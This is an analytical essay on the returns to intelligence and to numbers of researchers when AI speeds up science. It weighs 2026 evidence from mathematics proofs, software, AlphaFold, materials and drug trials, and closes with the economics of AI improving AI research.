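At ω = 0.75, doubling the rate of progress takes about 2.5 times the staff instead of four. The difference is much larger at the scale people imagine for AI.

Copies of one AI system may duplicate each other's work more than people do. A comment on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* gives the example of copies of one researcher dividing up a list of search results. Each copy follows the references it finds interesting, but they all find the same things interesting, so they end up reading the same papers. They would also neglect the same ideas. For example, a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. But copies can also share notes instantly, and a manager can assign them different approaches. The historical estimates of ω come from people, so we can't use them to tell which effect is larger.

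It is also unclear whether ω should apply to ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines people, AI systems and computing power for experiments into one measure of effort, and applies any diminishing returns to the whole. With ω = 0.5, making researchers twice as productive would raise progress by only 41%, the same as hiring twice as many. The paper makes this assumption so that it can use past data on human researchers to predict the effect of AI. But hiring another researcher adds someone whose work can overlap with that of others, while helping an existing researcher think better or faster does not. If duplication depended only on the number of researchers, doubling their productivity would double progress, and an estimate based on headcounts would badly understate the return to ability.

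A modeller can include very able researchers by converting a small gain in ability into an equivalent number of extra people, then repeating the conversion. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation better speeds up a field by a factor of 1.5, and that tripling the staff does the same. If every further standard deviation also gives a factor of 1.5, researchers almost six standard deviations better would make progress ten times as fast. In the model, this is equivalent to having about 500 times as many researchers. That figure is only a conversion and doesn't imply that 500 ordinary researchers could do the work of one genius. The result depends on whether the sixth standard deviation helps as much as the first, and there is very little data on that.

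Forecasts of AI progress often change ability, speed and numbers at once. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold rise in effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Forethought imagines each AI researcher surpassing the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. With ω = 0.5, the extra copies alone would speed up progress 32-fold. The effect of the greater capability is much harder to calculate. A commenter on the paper objects that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and sees no justification for its figure for diminishing returns to parallel labour.

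### Amodei's argument from biology

Amodei thinks ability matters a great deal for a few important discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He expects AI to speed up these discoveries tenfold and most other progress to follow from them, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

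Much depends on that second step. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half of the work doesn't speed up. If the two halves add together, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If they are complements with θ = −1, it becomes only 1.8 times as fast, because biologists can't use the new tools as quickly as they receive them.

Amodei infers high returns to intelligence partly from his claim that a tiny number of researchers make the discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Luck alone would produce few repeats. If 100 discoveries were spread at random among 10,000 equally able biologists, on average fewer than one pair would come from the same person.

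But success also brings money, students and equipment, which make further success more likely. Suppose the 10,000 biologists are still equally able, but 100 of them run well-equipped laboratories that make half the discoveries. About 12 pairs of discoveries would then share a discoverer. Repeat discoverers are therefore good evidence against pure luck, but they do little to show that talent explains the pattern rather than accumulated advantage.

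He also argues that people could have made many discoveries years earlier. Scientists have known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. However, a cleverer biologist in 1990 might still have lacked the evidence to make the connection. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences long before they established that these had anything to do with immunity, which took sequencing data and experiments as well as thought.

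Hindsight makes the connection look easier to spot than it was. In 1990, CRISPR was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and most of the others have not become famous tools. A fairer test would list the oddities biologists knew of in a given year, ask people or AI systems with no knowledge of later discoveries to pick the promising ones, and count how often they were right.

Some of the delays Amodei describes are evidence for a different bottleneck. He says that promising work, including the research behind mRNA vaccines, often waited years for support from other scientists. In those cases somebody already had the idea but lacked money and colleagues' confidence, so additional inventors of equal brilliance would have faced the same delays. Better judgement among the people awarding grants would have helped.

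His remaining evidence about ingenuity is that successful projects were often scrappy or afterthoughts, with little funding. But small projects could dominate a list of discoveries just because there are so many of them. If 10,000 small projects each had a 0.1% chance of a major discovery, and 20 large ones each had a 10% chance, the small projects would make ten discoveries on average and the large ones two. If a small project cost $500,000 and a large one $20 million, the large ones would still make more than twice as many discoveries per dollar. A cheap project may also depend on an expensive database that somebody else paid for.

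Amodei adds that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. This is a good reason to expect a large total effect from AI, but it supports having more researchers at least as much as smarter ones. His case for a high return to ability rests on his other observations, each of which has a plausible alternative explanation.

### Evidence from mathematics olympiads

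One way to separate talent from accumulated advantage is to measure ability before careers begin. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) did this with scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition in which secondary-school students attempt six problems for a maximum of 42 points. The study covered all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and linked them to records of doctorates, publications, citations and prizes.

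Among participants from the same country who competed in the same year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, so a participant who scored one standard deviation higher would have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later achievements.

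Some of this difference comes from who became a mathematician. About 22% of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance of earning one by one percentage point. A high scorer who took up research and a lower scorer who became a banker would produce the same pattern, even if the banker would have made an equally good mathematician.

Agarwal and Gaule therefore also compared people who had all earned doctorates in mathematics. On average, the 145 gold medallists among them outperformed the more than 9,000 graduates of the ten top-ranked programmes, and the gap was widest for the rarest achievements. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely as a graduate of a top-ten programme to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

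This fits Amodei's view that ability counts most for exceptional discoveries, but a 50-fold difference in prizes doesn't necessarily mean a 50-fold difference in progress. Only a few mathematicians win each time, so being slightly better than everyone else can greatly increase the odds of winning, just as a runner who is 1% faster can win every race. The comparison also rests on very few medalists, about nine people or 0.2% of the participants.

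Even among people this able, circumstances mattered about as much as scores. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. On both measures, coming from a rich country made as much difference as scoring roughly 13 points higher, which is more than a standard deviation. Agarwal and Gaule can't say exactly why, but possible explanations include worse universities, a greater need to earn money and different reasons for competing. If universities and money explain most of the gap, it is a clear case of talent needing complements.

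The paper also cites earlier studies that found weaker effects or larger obstacles. In Finland, army recruits' scores on a spatial reasoning test were only weakly related to becoming an inventor. In the United States, children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

An able newcomer may also displace someone else. Agarwal and Gaule mention research by Borjas and Doran, which found that after the Soviet Union collapsed, Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States crowded out some American mathematicians. Counting the newcomers' publications would therefore overstate what they added, at least where the number of university posts was fixed.

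These results are hard to extend to AI. Olympiad scores stop at 42 and all the participants are human, so the data cannot show what happens above the human range. Olympiad problems also have known solutions and strict time limits, while research requires people to form concepts and hypotheses. Skill at Olympiad problems seems to accompany at least some of these other abilities in teenagers, but it might not in an AI system trained heavily on competition problems.

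Returns could also be higher above the human range than within it. The best human mathematicians compete with others almost as good, so rivals would soon have found many of their results anyway. A system with abilities nobody had before might find it easy to solve a whole set of problems that nobody else could. Researchers could look for early signs of this by checking whether the gap in output between the best and the tenth-best person in a field is larger than you would expect from their gap in ability.

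### Choosing which experiment to run

Smarter researchers help much more than additional researchers when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run 50 experiments a year and 1% of the ideas it tests work. It will need about 100 experiments, or two years, to find a success. If better judgement raises the success rate to 5%, it will need about 20 experiments, or five months, with the same equipment.

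Saving experiments in this way can speed up research far more than thinking faster. Suppose a project spends 20% of its time on thinking and 80% on experiments. Making the thinking instantaneous would make the project 1.25 times as fast. If the researchers instead spent the same time thinking but chose experiments well enough to need only a fifth as many, the project would be 2.8 times as fast. In Jones's model, better choices raise productivity at the slow task, so the limit on gains from improving only the fast tasks doesn't apply.

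Hiring more people with the same judgement would produce more suggestions for experiments than the laboratory could run, and the suggestions would be no better. The extra people might help by voting on which experiments to try, because averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person. Polling copies of one AI system would probably help less, since they are likely to share the same mistakes.

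Good design can save even more. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer method is to give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools, with the first pool containing every compound whose first digit is 1, and so on. The pools that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, and so identify it. This takes ten tests instead of 500, and the laboratory can run them all on the same day. Ten tests are enough only if the compounds don't interfere with each other and the tests make no errors, so a real laboratory would need more.

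In a footnote, Amodei suggests that AI could design experiments better, learning more from a first round and using the second to focus on the key questions. He still expects experiments to need some repetition, because logic alone can't reveal everything. This is mainly why he expects biology to speed up tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

### A ceiling on intelligence

Without new information, even the most intelligent researcher needs ten yes-or-no tests to be sure of identifying the right compound among 1,000, because nine tests have only 512 possible sets of results. François Chollet's upper bound on intelligence in general would be a limit of this kind, reached by making the best possible use of the available information.

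Chollet claims only that the smartest people are fairly close to the bound. He accepts that machines have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says that people can mostly get these from external tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because much of the remaining error is due to chance, which no forecaster can eliminate.

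A weakness in Chollet's argument is that the bound applies to a given set of information. A researcher who has learned everything possible from blurry images can build a better microscope, and choosing what to measure next also takes intelligence. The bound may therefore keep rising as long as there are useful instruments left to build. This doesn't refute Chollet, since building instruments takes time and materials, but it makes his limit on discovery much less fixed.

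Small improvements near the bound can also matter more than they seem to. A system that gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing about 10 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 105 steps. This improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes tasks feasible in long proofs and engineering projects that would otherwise almost always fail.

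External tools can't fully replace a larger memory either. A biologist can look up almost any published fact, but only after suspecting that it is relevant. A team of specialists knows more than any one member, but they have to explain their knowledge to each other in words, and some patterns may be too complicated to convey that way. Amodei's hope that AI will connect scattered findings depends on AI having a broad memory of its own. The effect on the rate of discovery is the same whether that breadth counts as intelligence or just memory.

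There is also little reason to think evolution brought people close to the bound. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and already use 15–20% of the body's energy, constraints that a data centre doesn't share. This suggests there is some room above human intelligence but doesn't show how much, and the amount probably varies by subject. Chess programs play far better than any person, so the best human players were far from the bound in chess. If election results are mostly chance, good forecasters may already be close to the bound in predicting them.

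Even if Chollet is right, AI could speed up research through numbers alone, since companies can copy an AI system but can't quickly train more scientists. Duplicated research would then become the main constraint. At ω = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up this way would take a hundred times as many researchers, and enough laboratories and instruments to keep them busy.

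## Observed gains in mathematics, software and the laboratory sciences

Researchers can now use field evidence to test Jones's prediction that AI will speed up work done on computers far more than work that depends on experiments. They have studied AI's effects on both kinds of work, but measured different outcomes for each.

Some studies count activity, such as lines of code or draft papers. Others count finished output, such as checked theorems or released programs. A few try to measure value, meaning how much the finished work changes an outcome people care about. In Jones's model, activity is the output of single tasks and progress is the improvement in Z, so activity can rise enormously while progress barely changes.

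### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Mathematics should show the largest gains because it doesn't require experiments on cells or patients. A computer can also check proofs if they are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments.

In September 2026 Epoch AI tested how often AI systems could solve important open problems at a known price. The test used 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems before his death in 1996 (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from 652 that were still open. He wanted problems hard and interesting enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

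Five AI models each had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access, but they could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An attempt counted only if it produced a complete proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

Two successes against none could easily be luck. But Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different set-ups, and these make luck less likely:

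| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while four other models each failed at both, so it was probably better at the mathematics in those two problems.

Most of the money went to failed attempts. The main run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five, so the extra $200,000 bought three more solutions at about $67,000 each. Eleven times the spending produced two and a half times the solutions, which would be an elasticity of about 0.4, though five successes are too few for a reliable estimate.

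Epoch also reports that 172 attempts at other problems on the list all failed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would very likely have succeeded. More attempts by the same system were therefore a poor substitute for a more capable system, as Tadepalli's objection to the standard growth model would suggest.

A more capable system may have arrived within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, and that many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed. Most of the 68 problems had been open for decades, so solving a quarter of them in about two months is a very large acceleration. It is less clear how much of this came from a better model and how much from higher spending,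 because OpenAI did not work within Epoch's budget.

Epoch's own scores probably understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite. But Erdős's problems are a small part of mathematics, and Bloom's choice of the best ones was a matter of taste.

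### What happened to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that it had produced with an unreleased model. They cover 372 problems or groups of results, in fields from geometry to theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

That average leaves out the time the model spent on problems whose results OpenAI didn't publish. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant enough, or about one group of results for every 11 problems. If the model spent as long on every unpublished problem as on a published one, each group took closer to 32 hours. The true figure could be higher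 or lower, because the model may have given up early on some problems and solved others that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to list the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody outside the company can estimate the success rate by field.

The manuscripts vary widely in how thoroughly they have been verified. In late November 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. An OpenAI representative had earlier said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and accepts that some results without a Lean proof may be wrong.

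A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection. The true share of faulty papers is probably higher, since these corrections came within days and OpenAI found the problems itself. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some serious errors among the proofs without Lean versions.

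The count of manuscripts therefore still measures activity for a bit more than half of the results and finished output for the rest, provided that their Lean statements match the problems and their papers match the Lean proofs.

A computer-verified proof can differ from the one in the accompanying paper. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the written paper contained different arguments. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two proofs. Automated checking added only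 about a fifth to the time the model spent on the problem, but people then needed weeks to find out what had been checked.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the problem of understanding

A larger result followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. The 1859 hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, and so how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

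The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. This is finished output by any reasonable standard. The checking took a day, whereas peer reviewers could never have read all 17 million lines.

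People still did important parts of the work. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof also relies on concepts people had developed. So the result supports the claim that AI can do a very large share of a mathematician's tasks, but it doesn't show that AI can do all of them.

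Mathematics made extraordinary progress in 2026 if progress is measured by the number of important statements known to be true, but the gain so far is much smaller if it is measured by what mathematicians understand. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, was delighted that the hypothesis had been proved but noted that no person fully understands the proof.

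The October manuscripts gave experts much more to read, and reading them is slow. If an expert needed a week for each of the 722, reading them all would take about 15 years of work, and some would take much longer than a week. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Quality varies, though, and another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than OpenAI's previous ones had.

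A result can be useful before anyone understands it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, removed several technical difficulties from the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim, according to Kim himself. It adds that nobody had checked the proof yet and that Kim doubted whether anyone understood it. If the proof turns out to be wrong, any work he based on it will need to be corrected. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that an earlier result, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture on distances, has already inspired further work. Counting such follow-up results over several years would be a reasonable way to measure the value of a result in mathematics.

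Counting solved problems can also overstate AI's contribution, because it credits AI with the whole solution even when people had already done part of the work. OpenAI announced that the ten problems in its August collection had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. But experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, made a more serious accusation about Navier–Stokes, alleging that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

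### More code, slightly more software

Software is a useful second test because, like mathematics, it needs no laboratory. AI systems now write code, fix bugs and propose changes to existing programs. People still do much of the work of deciding what to build, reviewing the changes and persuading others to use the result.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%, and downloads, an indicator of the software's value, did not rise to match.

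Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation for the first drop. If coding had taken up about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. A 36% share is plausible for many teams. But 180% is the top of a range of estimates, and people may have used AI to make larger releases instead of more of them, so the calculation shows only that the two numbers are compatible.

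The lack of extra downloads is harder to interpret. It may mean that the additional software was not worth having. But people have limited time for new programs, so total downloads might stay level even if every program got better. Successful software also takes time to find users, and some of the new code may be for a single company or person, who would benefit from it without any downloads. A better measure would be how well software does its job, for example how many faults users encounter or how long a common task takes them.

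He and colleagues found a bottleneck in code review. In their study of 802 developers, the number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its baseline, and review became the limit. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept into a shared program. Suppose a team goes from opening 100 pull requests a week to opening 209, but its reviewers can handle only 120. The team can then accept only 20% more than before, and the other 89 join the queue each week. It must review less carefully, automate some of the reviewing or leave finished code unused.

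The number of pull requests is also an unreliable measure of output. It rises when a developer splits one change into three or an AI agent opens requests that nobody wanted. Counting only accepted requests would be better, though reviewers under pressure may accept worse changes.

Randomised trials give better evidence that AI caused a change. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies gave a random selection of developers an AI assistant that suggested code, and those developers completed about 26% more pull requests. The assistant was far less capable than current agents, so this result is a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The trials also did not measure whether the companies' software improved.

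Software therefore doesn't yet show the enormous gain that Jones's model allows for a field done on computers. One reply is that today's AI still performs too few of the tasks, and in the model it makes no difference whether the remaining ones are lab work or meetings. But this reply changes the prediction, because the gain then depends on how much of the work AI can do rather than on where the work takes place.

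### AlphaFold and the search for materials

In the laboratory sciences, AI does best at proposing things to test. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. They see the greatest effects so far in design, where AI can search a huge number of combinations, such as possible molecules. They expect larger gains in biology, which has plenty of data, than in parts of physics where surprising observations are rare. They assume, rather than show, that good judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years.

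AlphaFold, whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is the best-documented case. Finding one protein structure by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold's public database holds over 200 million predicted structures. The gain is large, but it is for one task.

Later research changed much less. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. A predicted shape seems to help biologists interpret their measurements, which makes prediction and experiment complements. If predictions were a substitute for experiments, biologists should have run fewer experiments. The comparison may overstate the effect, because ambitious groups probably adopted AlphaFold first and might have solved more structures anyway.

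For a structural biologist, an experimental structure is a finished result, but it is only a step towards a medicine. The same analysis found that research linked to AlphaFold was about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. This suggests that clinical researchers are making some use of this work, but we cannot tell from a citation whether any patient benefited.

The gap between proposals and finished output is even wider in materials science, where people still have to make and test what GNoME proposed. Automated laboratories could help, since they automate slow physical tasks as well as thinking. In 2023 the A-Lab team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and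 concluded that the A-Lab had produced no new materials. They thought most of its apparent successes were known compounds that the automated analysis had misidentified.

The robots sped up the synthesis, but not the skilled work of identifying what had been made. The same problem arises when an AI system's scripts run smoothly but give wrong numbers. A laboratory that makes 41 samples in 17 days needs a reliable way to identify them just as quickly, or a chemist must spend the next few months identifying them.

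One often-quoted measurement of AI's effect on materials research cannot be relied on. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI. In May 2025 MIT, where its author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper had seemed to offer a randomised comparison that ran from the first idea to the finished product, which is the evidence the field most lacks.

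### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts may be true, since Claude could have contributed an important idea to work that was already well advanced. But they imply very different returns to intelligence. If Claude found the system in a few days from public data, AI replaced years of laboratory work. If it needed the group's unpublished results, those years of work were one of its inputs, and its contribution should be measured by how much longer the group would have taken without it.

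A dated record of what the group already knew, what it told Claude and what Claude suggested could settle most of this. The harder question of what the group would have found without Claude would remain open, because nobody can rerun the project without it. To measure its model's contribution, a company could ask several groups to write down their best hypothesis before using the model, then count how often the final answer was both different and right.

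### Drugs designed with AI, phase by phase

Drug development is the clearest example of a slow field, because every candidate has to pass the same stages. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, usually in a small number of people. Phase II looks for signs that it works in patients, and Phase III tests it in many more. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hopes that AI can cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. That would speed up the work before Phase I but not the trials.

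Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, collected trial results up to 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, a rate well above the industry's historical average. Of the ten that had completed Phase II, four succeeded, which is about average.

We would expect this pattern if AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but no better than people at choosing which biological process to target. The numbers are too small to be sure. With four successes in ten, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so these drugs might be much better than average or much worse. Companies also decide which drugs to test and when to stop, and young companies may have chosen well-understood targets to show that their methods work. The drugs in the review were designed with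 systems that are now several generations old.

The number of new medicines AI produces depends on which trial phase it improves. Suppose half of all drugs pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II and half of those reach patients, so that one candidate in ten succeeds. Raising the Phase I rate to 21 in 24 increases this to 17.5%, which gives a company 75% more medicines from the same number of candidates. But the company also has to run 75% more Phase II and Phase III trials. If a shortage of money or willing patients prevents it from running more of those trials, it gets no more medicines than before. Doubling the Phase II success rate would double the number of medicines from each Phase II trial, regardless of the Phase I rate. Amodei's argument about drugs with large effects depends on an improvement in Phase II, which the ten results so far neither support nor rule out.

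A more recent trial is encouraging. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of these groups had only about 18 patients, and the uncertainty ranges for the two averages overlapped. Finding out whether the drug helps patients live longer will take a larger and longer trial, which AI cannot do much to speed up.

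### Do scientists who use AI have more impact?

Studies of millions of papers don't depend on a small number of drug trials or on disputed single discoveries. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, which is about 1.6 times as many per paper.

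Productive scientists with large teams and good computers are more likely to take up AI, and many of them would have published more than their peers even without it, so the study does not show that AI triples a scientist's output. Citations measure attention, which is limited, so scientists could not all receive five times as many citations if everyone used AI. The study also found a drawback for science as a whole, because research with AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This makes sense if scientists apply AI to problems that already have plenty of data.

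*Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) examined papers outside computer science from universities with a sustained record in AI research. Those that cited at least one AI paper generally received more citations over the next five years, but the difference varied considerably between fields. Senior researchers gained more from citing any AI work, while junior researchers gained more from citing a lot of it.

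The institutions with the largest proportional gains had intermediate AI expertise. Tan and colleagues suggest that these universities know enough to use AI well and remain close to the problems of other fields, while the best AI departments write papers that appeal more to other AI researchers. If this explanation is right, subject expertise complements AI expertise, and a university that already has plenty of AI expertise should invest in subject expertise.

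This study compares fields but cannot test Jones's prediction, because a paper can cite AI research without using AI or use AI without citing that research. The method also requires five years of citations, and the papers old enough to have them appeared before researchers could use chatbots or agents that run experiments.

### How well the prediction holds up

| Evidence | What it measures | Does it fit the prediction? |
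|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems and the Riemann hypothesis | Finished output | Yes |
| OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean proofs | Activity | Cannot tell |
| Software releases and downloads | Finished output and a rough sign of value | No, or not yet |
| AlphaFold and later experiments | Finished output in one field | Yes |
| Predicted and automatically made materials | Mostly activity | Yes, weakly |
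| AI-designed drugs in Phase II | Intermediate result | Cannot tell |
| The enzyme system | One disputed discovery | Cannot tell |
| Citations of papers that use or cite AI | Attention | Cannot tell |

The comparison between mathematics and the laboratory sciences favours Jones. Mathematical problems that had been open for decades were solved within months, while even AlphaFold, a nearly perfect example of AI excelling at a hard task, was associated with only about 40% more output at the next stage of research. But the timing of this evidence biases it in Jones's favour. A theorem counts as soon as a computer has checked its proof, whereas a drug designed in 2026 needs years of testing, so laboratory fields would look slow now even if AI eventually helped them just as much.

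Software needs no more laboratory equipment than mathematics does, yet its measured gains in finished output are closer to those from AlphaFold than to those in mathematics. The simplest explanation is that mathematicians can state exactly what they want and have a computer confirm that they got it, whereas a computer can't confirm that a program is worth using. If so, easy and reliable checking may matter more than whether a field needs experiments.

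If the gains from AI depend on how easily results can be checked, AI should speed up laboratory work wherever a quick test gives a clear answer, such as finding an enzyme that breaks down a given plastic. It should do less for economic theory, which needs no laboratory but has no agreed test of a good idea. If the gains depend instead on how much physical work a field requires, AI should help economic theory more than laboratory work. To test either explanation, researchers would need to list each field's tasks before measuring the gains. Otherwise they could explain away any disappointing result afterwards by finding a human task that held the field back.

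## AI research that improves AI

AI research should be among the fields that gain most from AI. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and researchers can often measure directly whether a change to a system helped. A better AI system may also help researchers build the next one, whereas a new cancer drug doesn't help chemists design another.

When AI is used to improve AI, each improvement makes it better at research, but the next improvement may be harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but this would happen only if the first effect is stronger.

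### When progress feeds itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and eight co-authors work out how strong the feedback has to be. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency (Z in the idea production function), which doubles when a company can train an equally capable system with half the computing power.

Past progress affects the next step by two routes. One is the difficulty parameter φ, as in any field. The other runs through AI itself: better algorithms give a more capable system from the same computers, and that system does more research. The strength of this second route is the product of the elasticities along it, so:

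total elasticity = φ + (elasticity of progress to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to efficiency)

If the total elasticity exceeds 1, the growth rate rises even with the same people and computers. Suppose efficiency is 100 and rising by 10 points a year, or 10%. With a total elasticity of 1.5, yearly progress is 11.5 points by the time efficiency reaches 110, so growth has risen to 10.5%. With a total elasticity of 0.5, yearly progress is only 10.5 points, so growth has fallen to 9.5%. AI may still be helping in the second case, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress.

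Without help from AI, progress would accelerate only if φ exceeded 1, and studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put it well below that. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration either, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. Even if progress passed the threshold for acceleration, the acceleration could later stop, because the elasticities can fall.

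### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is ω/(1 − φ). When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, efficiency triples each year. Research staff and computing power for experiments are also estimated to roughly triple, so the return is about 1, meaning that efficiency doubles about once for each doubling of research effort.

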